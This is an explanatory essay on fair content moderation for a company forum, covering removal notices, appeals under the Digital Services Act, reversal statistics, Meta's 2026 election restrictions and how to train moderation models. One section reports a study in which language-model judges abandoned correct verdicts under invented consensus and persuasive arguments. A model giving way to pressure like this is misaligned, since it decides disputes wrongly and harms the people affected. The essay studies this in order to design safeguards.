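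Advice on wording has the same problem. A guide from Yale's Social Media Governance Initiative (SMGI) recommends explanations partly because they help people respect an outcome they disagree with. That is useful when the removal was right, but a friendly notice does harm if it leads someone whose reply was wrongly removed to apologise and go away. Zhou and colleagues warn that platforms could misuse their findings to keep people posting rather than to treat them fairly.

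Some of the evidence should still apply. People can't contest a removal they haven't noticed or don't understand, and *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, found that this is common. Of 907 Reddit users surveyed a few hours after a removal, only 18% accepted that it was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. The survey can't show how many of those who didn't accept the removal had a legitimate complaint, but a specific reason would have helped them either way, by letting them see which rule they had broken or point out the error.

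People whose legitimate replies are removed probably also withdraw, as the study of Wikipedia newcomers suggests. The effect may even be worse for them than for people who broke the rules, since they have more reason to resent the removal.

### Objections to giving reasons

Many moderators dislike sending notices, and some of their reasons are good. For example, an explanation helps people get around the rules. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a test of a Reddit tool that warns people about the rules while they write a post. Users who had the tool started 5.7% fewer posts, and moderators removed about as many posts overall as they did without it. But users who submitted something were 17.7% more likely to have a moderator remove it if they had the tool. The researchers suspect that some had changed a few words to slip past AutoModerator. The tool may also have discouraged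 careful people and left a more stubborn group.

The company can limit evasion by naming the rule and the offending words but not the model's score or threshold. Members already have a right to know the rule, and a member who avoids removal by leaving out insults is complying with it. Evasion is a bigger problem with adverts. A one-line notice is enough when a person posted the advert, and automated bulk spam needs no notice.

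Volunteers also worry about abuse. In the MetaFilter thread, a moderator of two large Reddit communities described giving fewer explanations "in the interests of time and sanity", because some people argue about every decision and others reply with obscenities. Another commenter who had moderated had concluded that only reasonable people should be given reasons. Volunteers shouldn't have to explain removals under their own names to strangers who may abuse them. An automated notice whose replies go to a queue protects them better than a personal message, and posters in the Reddit data didn't seem to mind it more. A shared team account also protects volunteers, but it had the worst withdrawal figures.

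The cost in time was a serious objection when people had to type each explanation. Jhaver asked in Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community* whether it was fair to expect this of unpaid moderators. One of the moderators on MetaFilter observed that explaining every removal in order to prevent 20% of future ones would not reduce the workload. The arithmetic supports this. If a decision takes *d* minutes, an explanation takes *e* minutes and explanations prevent a fifth of removals, the moderator saves time only when

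0.8(*d* + *e*) < *d*, or *e* < *d*/4.

If a decision takes one minute, the explanation has to take less than 15 seconds. Few people can write a specific and polite explanation that quickly, but a moderator can choose a prepared reason from a menu or approve a model's draft in about that time. A forum that gives reasons because it owes them to posters may be willing to spend longer.

The hardest objection to answer is that the stated reason may not be the real one. A classifier produces only a score, so any reason added afterwards is a guess. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with its decision, or one vague enough to fit almost any reply. Such a notice might be worse than none, since the writer would use their appeal to argue against the wrong reason.

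The company can reduce this risk by having the model record the rule and the exact words at issue before it decides, and by basing the notice on that record. It can then test the stated reason. If the notice gives the word "garbage" as the reason, someone can change the word to "poor" and run the reply through the model again. If the model still removes the reply, "garbage" wasn't the whole reason. For a classifier, an honest notice would read "Our software rated this reply as a likely insult" and offer a human check.

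### Two notices for reply B

The model should leave B up. But suppose it wrongly removes B as an attack on a person. This is a bad notice:

> Your post was removed because it goes against our community guidelines. We want everyone to feel welcome here! Please read the guidelines carefully before you post again.

The writer can't tell which post this means, which rule they broke or whether anyone read the reply. The cheerful second sentence implies that they made somebody feel unwelcome, and there is no way to object. João Gonçalves and colleagues found in 2023 that referring people to generic guidelines made a deletion seem less fair, according to Zhou and colleagues' summary. A better notice would be:

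> We removed your reply to "Changes to our plans": "The pricing plan is garbage and the cost table contradicts itself." We applied our rule against attacks on people because we treated the word "garbage" as an attack. Our moderation software found and removed the reply. Nobody reported it, and no person has checked it yet. If you think we got this wrong, you can choose "Ask a person to check", and we will put the reply back if it didn't break the rule. "Your options" lists other ways to challenge the decision.

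This notice is longer than the bad one, but every sentence contains something the writer can use. It includes no request to rephrase the criticism, because that would imply the criticism was at fault. It also makes the mistake easy to see, since the rule is about people and the quoted word describes a pricing plan.

The company could also add a line to the template for this rule, "Person or group attacked", which the model would have to fill in before removing anything. For D it would write "Priya in billing". For B it would have nobody to name, and the company could set the system to leave a reply up whenever that line is blank.

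## Handling appeals and restoring replies

Suppose the writer of B chooses "Ask a person to check" and adds, "I called the plan garbage, not a person." A sound appeal would then go like this:

1. A new reviewer judges B without seeing the first verdict or the model's score.
2. The reviewer reads the whole thread, including the announcement and its table.
3. After recording a provisional verdict, the reviewer reads the writer's explanation.
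4. The reviewer makes a final decision while people are still reading the thread.
5. If the removal was wrong, the company puts B back in its original place.
6. The company cancels any penalty that followed from the removal.

A reviewer who has just read the model's verdict, "attack on a person", will tend to look for an attack. But hiding the verdict is hard, because a reply in an appeals queue has presumably been removed. The company can address this by also hearing appeals against decisions to leave replies up. If the model had left D up, for example, Priya could object. With both kinds of appeal in one queue, the reviewer can't tell from the queue alone what the model decided.

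The writer's explanation comes third because it will usually reveal the first verdict. It may also contain something the thread doesn't, such as what C's writer meant by "the small ones". *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes two European dispute bodies that pass the user's explanation to the platform and invite it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases at one body, User Rights, and in 16 of 165 cases at the other. The explanations may not account for all the reversals, since the platforms also had to look at the posts again. The rate at User Rights ranged from about 2% for one platform to over half for another, so much seems to depend on a platform's willingness to reconsider.

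The deadline should depend on how quickly people stop reading. If the number of new readers halves every *h* hours, a reply restored after *t* hours still reaches this share of the people who would have seen it:

share = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If readership has a half-life of 12 hours, a reply restored after 90 minutes reaches 92% of its potential readers. After a day it reaches 25%, and after three days under 2%. The company could set its deadline at one half-life, so that a wrongly removed reply keeps at least half its readers. A help page that people find through search engines might have a half-life of months, so a week's delay would matter little.

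The forum should put a restored reply back where it was in the thread, with its original date, votes and answers. If the forum reposted it at the bottom, its writer would seem to be reviving an old quarrel. But people who have already read the thread won't scroll back to find it, so the forum should also list it once as new activity, marked "Restored after review".

It's easy to restore a reply but overlook the penalties that followed its removal. If three removals lead to a week's suspension and B was the third, the suspension has to end too. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* describes a Romanian user whom TikTok had suspended over a post it considered hate speech. The Appeals Centre, an independent body that hears disputes about six social networks, found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the "strike"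 from the user's record, and TikTok did both.

The company also has to decide whether readers can see a reply while its appeal is pending. An off-topic comment does so little harm that the company could restore it as soon as its writer appeals, and take it down again if the reviewer upholds the removal. A threat or a customer's bank details should stay hidden until the review is finished.

### Appeals under European law

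Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain about a moderation decision, free of charge, for at least six months. The right covers people whose posts the platform removed and people whose reports it rejected. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse a mistaken decision "without undue delay" and give the complainant a reasoned answer. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely on automation alone to make them.

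A model can therefore sort appeals, find the relevant part of the thread and draft an answer, but in Europe a person must be responsible for the outcome. Platforms elsewhere may have no such duty. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who were wrongly banned could often appeal only through more AI.

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, such as User Rights or the Appeals Centre. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page from the Czech telecoms regulator (CTU), the body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee and can still go to court. If the user wins, the platform pays all the fees, according to the European Commission. The decision isn't binding, but both sides must engage in good faith.

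Good faith has produced very different results across platforms. Eder and colleagues report that complainants at User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of those against Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in seeing platforms comply, but the gap between two platforms at the same body is still striking.

Micro and small firms are exempt from both articles. If the software company has fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover, it can choose its own procedure. One person could handle the six steps in a few minutes per appeal.

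### Why reversal rates are not error rates

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

From April 2025 to March 2026, the Appeals Centre's staff could see the disputed content in nearly 3,000 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

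| Type of dispute | Cases in which staff saw the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

It would be wrong to conclude that platforms make mistakes in 30% or 52% of their removals. These are shares of the decisions that people contested, and people don't contest decisions at random. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly removed posters who appeal and *b* the share of rightly removed posters who appeal. If reviewers make no mistakes, then

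reversal rate = *ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*].

Two invented forums show how little this reveals about *e*. Each removes 1,000 replies and receives 100 appeals.

| | Wrongful removals | Appeals against wrongful removals | Appeals against correct removals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Forum 2 | 500 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Forum 2 makes five times as many mistakes, but most of the people it wrongs don't appeal. They might not know their reply was removed, or might have decided the forum isn't worth the trouble. An auditor can use appeals to find examples of mistakes, but has to check a random sample of decisions to learn how common mistakes are.

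The cases that reach the Appeals Centre have gone through more selection. About two-thirds of the left-up posts its staff reviewed had been reported as hate speech, and three campaigning organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, presumably choosing posts that seemed to break the rules. The 63% is still a warning to anyone who would respond to the 52% by telling platforms to remove less. Platforms also leave up things their own rules prohibit, and a company that looks only at appeals from people like the writer of B won't hear from people like Priya.

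In harassment and bullying cases, which are the closest to the choice between B and D, the Appeals Centre overturned 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave a post up. Its staff therefore agreed with the platform on most decisions of both kinds, though the numbers are small.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the Appeals Centre made a *default decision* for the user. Platforms lost 88% of all cases if these are included, but most of those losses aren't proven mistakes, because nobody outside the platform had examined the post. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. Defaults also made up about two-thirds of decisions on removed posts, compared with about one-third on posts left up. One likely reason is that staff can open a link to a post that is still online, but only the platform has a copy of a removed one. The software company should keep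 each removed reply, together with the thread as it stood, until the appeal deadline has passed.

A default decision may not help the user either. Appeals Centre Europe reports that frustrated users write to it every week, and it still doesn't receive consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's wrongful removal of a blurred nude, and got the picture back the following March. People can still enjoy a photograph after such a long delay, but by the formula above, a reply restored to the price thread after 65 days would have almost no readers left.

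### Meta's restrictions during the 2026 elections

In autumn 2026 Meta restricted the accounts of a president, a protest movement and a candidate for the US Senate shortly before elections. Meta restricted whole accounts and pages rather than single replies, but these cases show how much harm a short delay can do.

In the earliest case, Meta disabled Brazilian President Lula's Facebook page on September 23 and restricted his campaign's advertising account without giving his party a reason, according to *Meta Blocks President Lula's Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* (Cunha, 2026). The page was back within two days. In October, the campaign took its complaints, including the one about translations, to the electoral court. A Brazilian newspaper reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than those of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro.

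Meta again denied bias and blamed technical errors. The court ordered it to treat the campaigns equally and threatened to fine it 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day if it didn't. Meta then listed 17 measures, including a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising accounts (Wallace describes the filings). Lula still won the runoff on October 25.

The No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held nearly 3,000 events across the United States on Saturday, October 17, to encourage early voting. Meta suspended its Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time that day. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, but the organisers didn't regain full access until 5:33 p.m., according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

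Meta apologised and gave two explanations in two days. On Saturday its spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). On Sunday Stone instead blamed a tool based on Anthropic's Claude, which had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the usual rate and looked like a bot. He didn't say who was running it. If the coalition had appealed on Saturday evening, it would have argued against the wrong reason.

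The third case came ten days later, a week before the midterm elections. Instagram suspended Angie Nixon's campaign page for Latino voters while Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, was holding a rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. The notice cited "account integrity" and gave her until April 25, 2027 to appeal (Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). The page returned about an hour later. Meta had given no public explanation by October 29 (McMorris (2026), in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*), though according to Wallace it has blamed errors in its systems in all three cases.

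Critics suspect Meta of bias. Legum lists other critics of Trump whose accounts or advertisements Meta had blocked, and points to Meta's donations to Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom. But a list of mistakes that hurt one side doesn't show how often Meta made the same mistakes about the other, and Bolsonaro's campaign complained too. Brazil's electoral prosecutors made the better argument that the errors differed by candidate. Even that isn't conclusive, because a faulty fraud filter could affect one campaign more if it advertised differently.

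Outsiders would need to compare restrictions on similar accounts on both sides, but Meta hasn't published the figures. The Oversight Board (2026) complained that the company cites how many accounts it removes but has no public measure of how well its election enforcement works. The Board also thought Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error, and that expert reviewers should have handled the restrictions on Lula's advertising.

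Meta corrected the two American mistakes very quickly by the standards of most appeals. An automated review restored the No Kings account, which suggests that software can help undo moderation mistakes. But Nixon's page was down while the campaign was posting live from a rally, and restoring a page after a rally has finished cannot help anyone attend. If interest in the No Kings events halved every 90 minutes, an invented but plausible figure, only about 15% of the audience the organisers had when the account went down would have been left by the time they could post again.

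Nixon had 180 days to appeal, but the election was seven days away. Out-of-court decisions in the European Union take 65 days on average, so if Florida were in the EU and Nixon had needed one, the average wait would have ended on December 31. Prominent people can at least complain to reporters while they wait, but the writer of C can't.

When a delay would do this much damage, checking before acting is better than offering a faster appeal. Meta's cross-check programme can guarantee human review before Meta acts against important civic organisations, and the Oversight Board asked why No Kings wasn't in it. The software company could do something similar without favouring important people. On the day of a big announcement, it could require a person to approve every removal in the announcement's thread, except removals of adverts and threats.

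### Whether a model changes its mind for good reasons

A forum with too few reviewers will be tempted to let a model decide appeals. The model would have to change its verdict when the writer of B points out that "garbage" describes a plan, but keep it when the writer of D only insists that the verdict is wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested nine language models for this kind of steadiness, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1.

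The researchers gave the models 14 judging tasks drawn from six sets of examples, which covered safety, toxicity, machine-written text and answers to political questions. Some tasks called for one of two verdicts and others for a score from 1 to 5. After each verdict, the researchers challenged the model for up to ten rounds, whether or not the verdict was right. In one version, another language model wrote the challenges and adapted them to the judge's replies. The table shows how often, on average, the nine models changed their verdicts on whether a text was toxic.

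| Challenge | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 19% |
| A counterargument | 14% |
| A claim of expert authority | 17% |
| A made-up claim that other reviewers disagree | 25% |
| Adaptive arguments from another model | 69% |

Models changed only 2–9% of their verdicts across all the tasks when the researchers repeated a question, added random characters to the prompt or reordered the arguments, compared with 25–71% for the scripted challenges and 62–91% for the adaptive ones. By a different measure in the same paper, about half of the verdicts differed from the original by the tenth round of adaptive arguments.

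The toxicity results suggest that pressure changed verdicts more than reasoning did. A counterargument changed fewer verdicts than an expression of doubt, and an invented consensus changed more than either. Where the researchers knew the right answer, 56–63% of the changes under scripted challenges were for the worse, as were 70% of those under the adaptive persuader.

These percentages depend partly on how accurate the judge was to begin with. If a judge is right 80% of the time and changes its verdicts at random, 80% of the changes will be for the worse. A figure of 60% could therefore mean that the models gave way more readily when they were wrong, as a good judge should, but not selectively enough to become more accurate. The researchers also challenged correct and incorrect verdicts alike. People who appeal may be right more often than those challenges were, in which case giving way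 would do less harm.

The rates are probably too high for ordinary replies, because the researchers chose borderline examples. On a more typical sample from one safety set, scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader changed them as often as it had on the borderline examples. The study didn't test people, who also give in to persistence. Newer models may be steadier. The three models with reasoning switched on kept their verdicts most often, but they differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

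When a model had to choose between two verdicts, it switched to the stricter one, such as "toxic", more often than to the more lenient one. An employee who keeps reporting B could therefore have a better chance of getting it removed than its writer has of getting it restored.

*Jagged Judges* gives automated moderation appeals as an example of where the problem could matter, and its results suggest some precautions. The reviewing model should be a fresh copy that hasn't already given a verdict. It should receive one explanation rather than ten rounds of argument, because the adaptive persuader gained ground with every round. The company can also use software to remove claims about who agrees with the writer before the model reads the explanation. Even with these precautions, a persuasive explanation can still sway the model, and posters can now use a language model to write one.

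The researchers also found that they could easily identify risky cases by counting how many of the nine models agreed on each example before any challenge. The smaller the majority, the more often models later changed their verdicts, with an average correlation of about 0.59 in magnitude. Asking one model the same question repeatedly predicted changes less well, with a correlation of 0.42. The company could therefore put each appeal to three different models and send it straight to a person if they disagree. A person should also confirm any refusal, even a unanimous one, since models can share a mistake.

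Before the company lets a model decide appeals, it can test whether the model responds to reasons. It can attach the explanation "I called the plan garbage, not a person" to D, where it is false, and attach a worthless explanation to B, such as "I'm a lawyer and three moderators agree with me." A model that responds to reasons should keep D down and restore B in both versions of the appeal. If the model restores D, the company shouldn't let it decide appeals.

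## Training a model to make these judgments

Appeals correct wrongful removals one at a time. If the model keeps labeling B abusive, the company will want to change the model, and the obvious training data is the company's record of what moderators removed and left up. That record is large and costs nothing to collect, but it includes removals that moderators shouldn't have made.

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies, said in a talk (Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*) that trained classifiers statistically copy the decisions of people who are bad at the task. For example, the video-game classifier that Kim and colleagues trained picked up its moderators' dislike of criticism.

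### Bias in past removals

*Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) examines political bias in removals by Reddit's volunteer moderators. Using comments removed from 1.2 million users, the researchers estimated people's political leanings from their language and networks. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments whose politics differed from their own. The researchers also matched users who had lost comments with similar users, and found that a removal discouraged people from discussing politics in the same community. In a simulation, biased removals intensified echo chambers.

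On a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat, the average moderator scored 62, close to the average user's 58 (Dataconomy, 2024). A forum therefore can't rule out bias by showing that its moderators resemble its members on average.

Records like these don't show how much of the difference is bias, because people who argue against the majority may also be angrier and ruder. In an interview with Godfrey (2024), *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, Justin Huang says social media managers often recommend removing comments from "haters" to create an echo chamber of good opinion about a brand. This should worry the software company, because a company that followed this advice for years would have thousands of examples that would train a model to remove replies like A.

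Experiments can separate moderators' bias from commenters' rudeness because the experimenter chooses the comments. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues ran three such experiments. They first asked American participants for their views on abortion or guns. Two weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated job, the same people helped a discussion site delete inappropriate comments. Each participant saw equal numbers of comments from both sides.

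| Experiment | Participants | Opposing comments removed | Supporting comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 2017 | 223 | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Abortion, 2019 | 540 | 32.4% | 20.6% |
| Guns, 2020 | 371 | 37.0% | 27.9% |

The differences were 0.25, 0.58 and 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. The 2017 result is the least reliable because the researchers hadn't made the two sides' comments equally offensive beforehand.

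The paper's summary correctly states that people removed opposing comments selectively even when these were courteous, but the effect was modest. Courtesy protected dissenters quite well, as participants in the later two experiments removed only 6–7% of inoffensive comments, compared with 47% and 58% of offensive ones. Among inoffensive comments, the gap in removals between opposing and supporting comments widened by two or three percentage points for each standard deviation increase in how strongly participants identified with their cause. The participants were online survey workers, so experienced moderators might do better.

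A modest bias in the labels can become a large one in the model's decisions. Suppose employees who like the new prices removed complaints and compliments at the rates in the 2019 experiment. A classifier trained on their decisions would give a typical complaint a score of about 0.32 and a typical compliment about 0.21. If the forum sends everything above 0.30 to a reviewer, as in the earlier example of insults, the reviewer would see every typical complaint and no typical compliments.

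### Separate labels

A moderator's "remove" doesn't tell the model whether the problem was the insult, the subject, the grammar or the opinion. The people who label training examples, usually called annotators, should therefore answer five questions about each reply:

1. Does it break a published rule? If so, which rule and which words?
2. Is it connected with the post, under the forum's off-topic rule?
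3. Does it have a reasonable reading in the thread?
4. Is its tone harsh?
5. Does the writer seem to be taking part in good faith?

For the five replies to the price announcement, the answers could look like this:

| Reply | Rule broken | On-topic | Clear | Harsh | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **B** | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **C** | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
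| **D** | Attack on a person | Doubtful | Yes | Slightly | Can't tell |
| **E** | Advertising | No | Yes | No | Doubtful |

B has the harshest tone but breaks no rule, so training a model on labels for both tone and rule-breaking can help it tell them apart. Herrmann and colleagues' study of memes supports this, since one of their models became more accurate when it was trained on incivility, intolerance and hate together.

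Only an answer to the first question can justify removal. The forum has rules on relevance and clarity but none on tone. Good faith is the riskiest label, because annotators have to guess what a stranger intended and may assume the worst of people they disagree with. The company should use this label only in the writer's favour, for example to offer a revision instead of a suspension.

Asking five questions doesn't remove the annotators' biases. Someone who finds B obnoxious may also mark it off-topic. The company can reduce this by giving different questions to different people. It can also do as the experimenters did and ask annotators what they think of the price rise a couple of weeks before they label the replies. If those who like the new prices find more violations among the complaints, the company will know about that difference before it trains the model. The billing department shouldn't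 supply all the labels for replies about billing.

### Wikipedia's two scores

Wikipedia tried separate labels on a large scale. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, launched a scoring service called ORES. Aaron Halfaker, who had led the study of discouraged newcomers, developed it with colleagues. ORES separately estimated the probability that each new edit was damaging and the probability that its author had meant well.

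Volunteers labelled a sample of about 20,000 edits for training the English models, answering both questions about each edit. A program turned each edit into a list of measurements, such as the number of swear words it added, the amount of text it deleted and the age of the editor's account. It then fitted a large set of small decision trees to the labels, once for damage and once for good faith.

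Together, the two scores suggest what to do with an edit.

| | Author meant well | Author did not mean well |
|---|---|---|
| **Damaging** | A newcomer breaks a table: repair it and explain | Vandalism: undo it and warn the author |
| **Not damaging** | An ordinary edit: leave it | Rare: leave it and perhaps watch the account |

Wikipedia's page of recent changes let experienced editors search for edits that were probably damaging but well-meant, so they could help the people who made them. A single score for bad edits would not have distinguished these people from vandals.

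Wikimedia's documentation gives each English model an area under the ROC curve of a little over 0.9. This means that, given a random damaging edit and a random harmless one, the damage model would rate the damaging one higher about nine times in ten. This is good, but precision can still be low, because only a few per cent of all edits were damaging. The good-faith score is also less impressive than it sounds. Most edits are obviously well-meant, so a model can score highly without being much good at telling clumsy newcomers from vandals among the damaging edits, which is the useful task.

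Italian editors noticed that the system counted "ha", which means "has" in Italian, as laughter. Users also found that an early version rated edits by people without accounts too harshly, and the developers switched to a different kind of model partly to reduce this. Careful labels don't help much if the model can predict them from a shortcut, such as whether the editor has an account.

Wikimedia has since replaced ORES with a newer service and encourages developers to use models that predict whether other editors will undo an edit. These models need no hand-labelling and work in many more languages. But they learn from what editors rejected, so they have the same problem as models trained on past removals.

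### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree even when they know the rules well. Willner recalled asking twelve Facebook employees, who had been doing the work for a year, which images they would report as child sexual abuse. They agreed only about 40% of the time.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that agreement between people depends heavily on which posts they are judging. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81). Two of them then chose the better decision on posts where two AI models disagreed, and their agreement fell to 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the two people chose the same answer only 40% of the time. They had more ways to differ because they could also answer "both" or "neither", but agreement this low is still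 weak support for treating either person's answer as correct.

Suppose ten annotators judge whether reply C is clear. The seven who are native English speakers call it unclear, but the three who learned English as adults understand it at once. The company has three common ways to turn their answers into training data.

Majority vote labels reply C as unclear and leaves no record in the training data that anyone understood it. If the same three people are outvoted on hundreds of similar replies, the model will confidently reject the kind of English they write.

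**Keeping the distribution** records that 70% called C unclear. During training, the model pays a penalty for its predicted probability *p* of

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 0.7. The model therefore learns to be unsure about C, and a forum with a threshold of 0.8 would leave the reply up. But the 70% depends on whom the company hired. With nineteen native speakers and one learner who answered in the same way, it would be 95%, and the forum would remove C.

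**Jury learning**, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit. The model learns to predict how each annotator would label a reply. The forum's owner then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, six of whom learned English as adults, and the system predicts the jurors' answers and combines them. This jury would split evenly on C. When online moderators chose their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the model's decisions.

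A jury can give a minority reading more weight than its share of the annotators, or less, since nothing stops the company from filling the jury with its own sales staff. Predicting how a particular group will answer can also turn into stereotyping, especially if the data contains only three people from that group. The forum should publish the make-up of any jury it uses and give members a say in it.

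Reply C, though, doesn't need a vote. Under the forum's rule, a reply is unclear only if it has no reasonable reading, so one annotator who supplies a reading that fits the thread settles the question. The other nine can check the reading, but they can't outvote it because they didn't think of it. Similarly, anyone who calls B an attack on a person should have to name the person. The company can keep the distribution for questions that are matters of degree, such as how harsh B sounds. If annotators still disagree about a violation after giving their reasons, the rule probably needs rewriting, and the reply shouldn't go into the training data as a clear example.

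### Training pairs

Good labels may still leave patterns that mislead the model. If most insults in the data are blunt and most legitimate replies are polite, the model can do well by removing bluntness. Training pairs prevent this by changing one thing at a time. Here is a set about the cost table:

| Reply | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The cost table seems to contradict itself. Could you check it?" | Polite complaint | Keep |
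| "The cost table contradicts itself. Fix it." | Blunt complaint | Keep |
| "Cost table say one price up top, then other price down bottom." | Complaint in non-standard English | Keep |
| "The cost table is perfectly clear. Leave it alone." | Blunt support for the company | Keep |
| "With respect, the person who made the cost table may be too dim for the job." | Polite insult | Remove |
| "Whoever made the cost table is an idiot." | Blunt insult | Remove |
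| "Who make this cost table, he idiot." | Insult in non-standard English | Remove |
| "Anyone who can't read the cost table is an idiot." | Insult to the company's critics | Remove |

Each type of legitimate reply has a counterpart that breaks the rule, so half of the polite replies and half of the blunt ones are removed. The model therefore can't predict the label from politeness, grammar or support for the company. It can still predict removal from the word "idiot", which appears only in removed replies. The company should add an example that contains the word but stays up, such as "Please don't call the person who made the cost table an idiot".

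The last experiment by Ashokkumar and colleagues used a similar method, with an offensive and an inoffensive version of each of 28 comments about guns. The offensive versions aren't a perfect model for a forum, because some insulted the reader while others only added swear words to the same point. Under the software company's rules, a moderator would remove the insulting comments but leave up those that only added swearing.

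People who write in a dialect or a second language should write the non-standard examples. An AI model asked to imitate their writing may caricature it, and may remove the features that matter if asked to correct its own text. Invented examples also tend to be tidier than real replies, so the company should mix in real ones.

*PluRule* has a good method for finding these. It pairs a Reddit comment that a moderator publicly said broke a rule with a comment from the same discussion that drew no such response. When several comments qualify, it gives priority to those that share more of the conversation and have fewer votes. The low votes make these comments especially useful here, because many will be legitimate but unwelcome. Some may be violations that no moderator noticed, however, so a person should check them before they are used for training.

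The company can also tell the training program directly that two replies deserve the same treatment. If *s*(*x*) is the model's score for a polite complaint and *s*(*x*′) its score for the blunt version, the program can minimise

label error + λ[*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)]²,

where λ sets how heavily it penalises a difference between the two scores. Google researchers proposed a similar penalty in 2019 for comments that differ only in the identity group they mention. The label error has to stay in the formula, because a model could otherwise satisfy the penalty by giving every reply the same score.

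Finally, the rules can vary. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to read a comment with a community's full list of rules and pick the one it broke. For one model, they shuffled and renumbered the rules during training and randomly left one out, sometimes the very rule the comment had broken. This discourages the model from memorising that certain comments are always bad. The software company could do the same with "This plan is fucking brilliant", which should come down only if the rules ban swearing.

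### Fine-tuning or a written policy

The company can fine-tune a classifier by continuing to train an existing model on its examples, or it can give a general language model the written rules. A classifier is cheaper to run but may need new labels when the rules change. Willner estimated that training a large one takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

Samory and colleagues' models are a compromise, small enough to train on a gaming graphics card but able to take the rules as input each time. On Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums, the better of the two models had an F1 score of 0.97 on rules against publishing private information and 0.78 on off-topic rules. Both models did worse on 20 communities and 20 rules held back from training, but they generally still beat earlier classifiers. Their mistakes were more often missed violations than false alarms, which is the better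 kind of error for a model that advises human moderators.

Larger models need no such training, but unfamiliar rules are still hard for them. On *PluRule*, GPT-5.2 was right 58% of the time, while always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. It reached 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort posts. This suggests that a model needs more guidance than the words "off-topic" to judge relevance well. The labels come from past moderators, though, so some of the model's apparent errors may be the moderators' mistakes.

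GPT-5.2 made one of its mistakes on a comment in a community about Santa Monica. The commenter told someone "You must work for Dell" and then called a businessman a rude name. The moderator had cited a rule against accusing opponents of being paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the general rule about respect because of the rude name.

Majumdar and colleagues tested how much detail a written policy should contain. They gave models Bluesky's labels alone, with the reasons behind the policy, or with detailed instructions on what each label covers and its exceptions. With the detailed instructions, models flagged roughly half as many posts and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%. Much of the detail concerned sexual and graphic images, because the instructions Bluesky's staff use for rude posts aren't public, so the gain might be smaller for arguments about prices. The result is still a good reason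 to write "criticism of a product is not an attack" into the policy rather than rely on the word "attack" alone. But a model may not use all of a long policy. When asked to justify its decisions, Google's open model Gemma 4 never cited half of the policy's 177 rules.

Models made for safety did worse than the general models they were built from. All four models in this table read Bluesky's full policy and judged a random sample of posts. Recall is the share of violations a model caught.

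| Model | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, general | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 4, made from Llama 4 | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Mistral, general | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Shieldstral, made from Mistral | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 |

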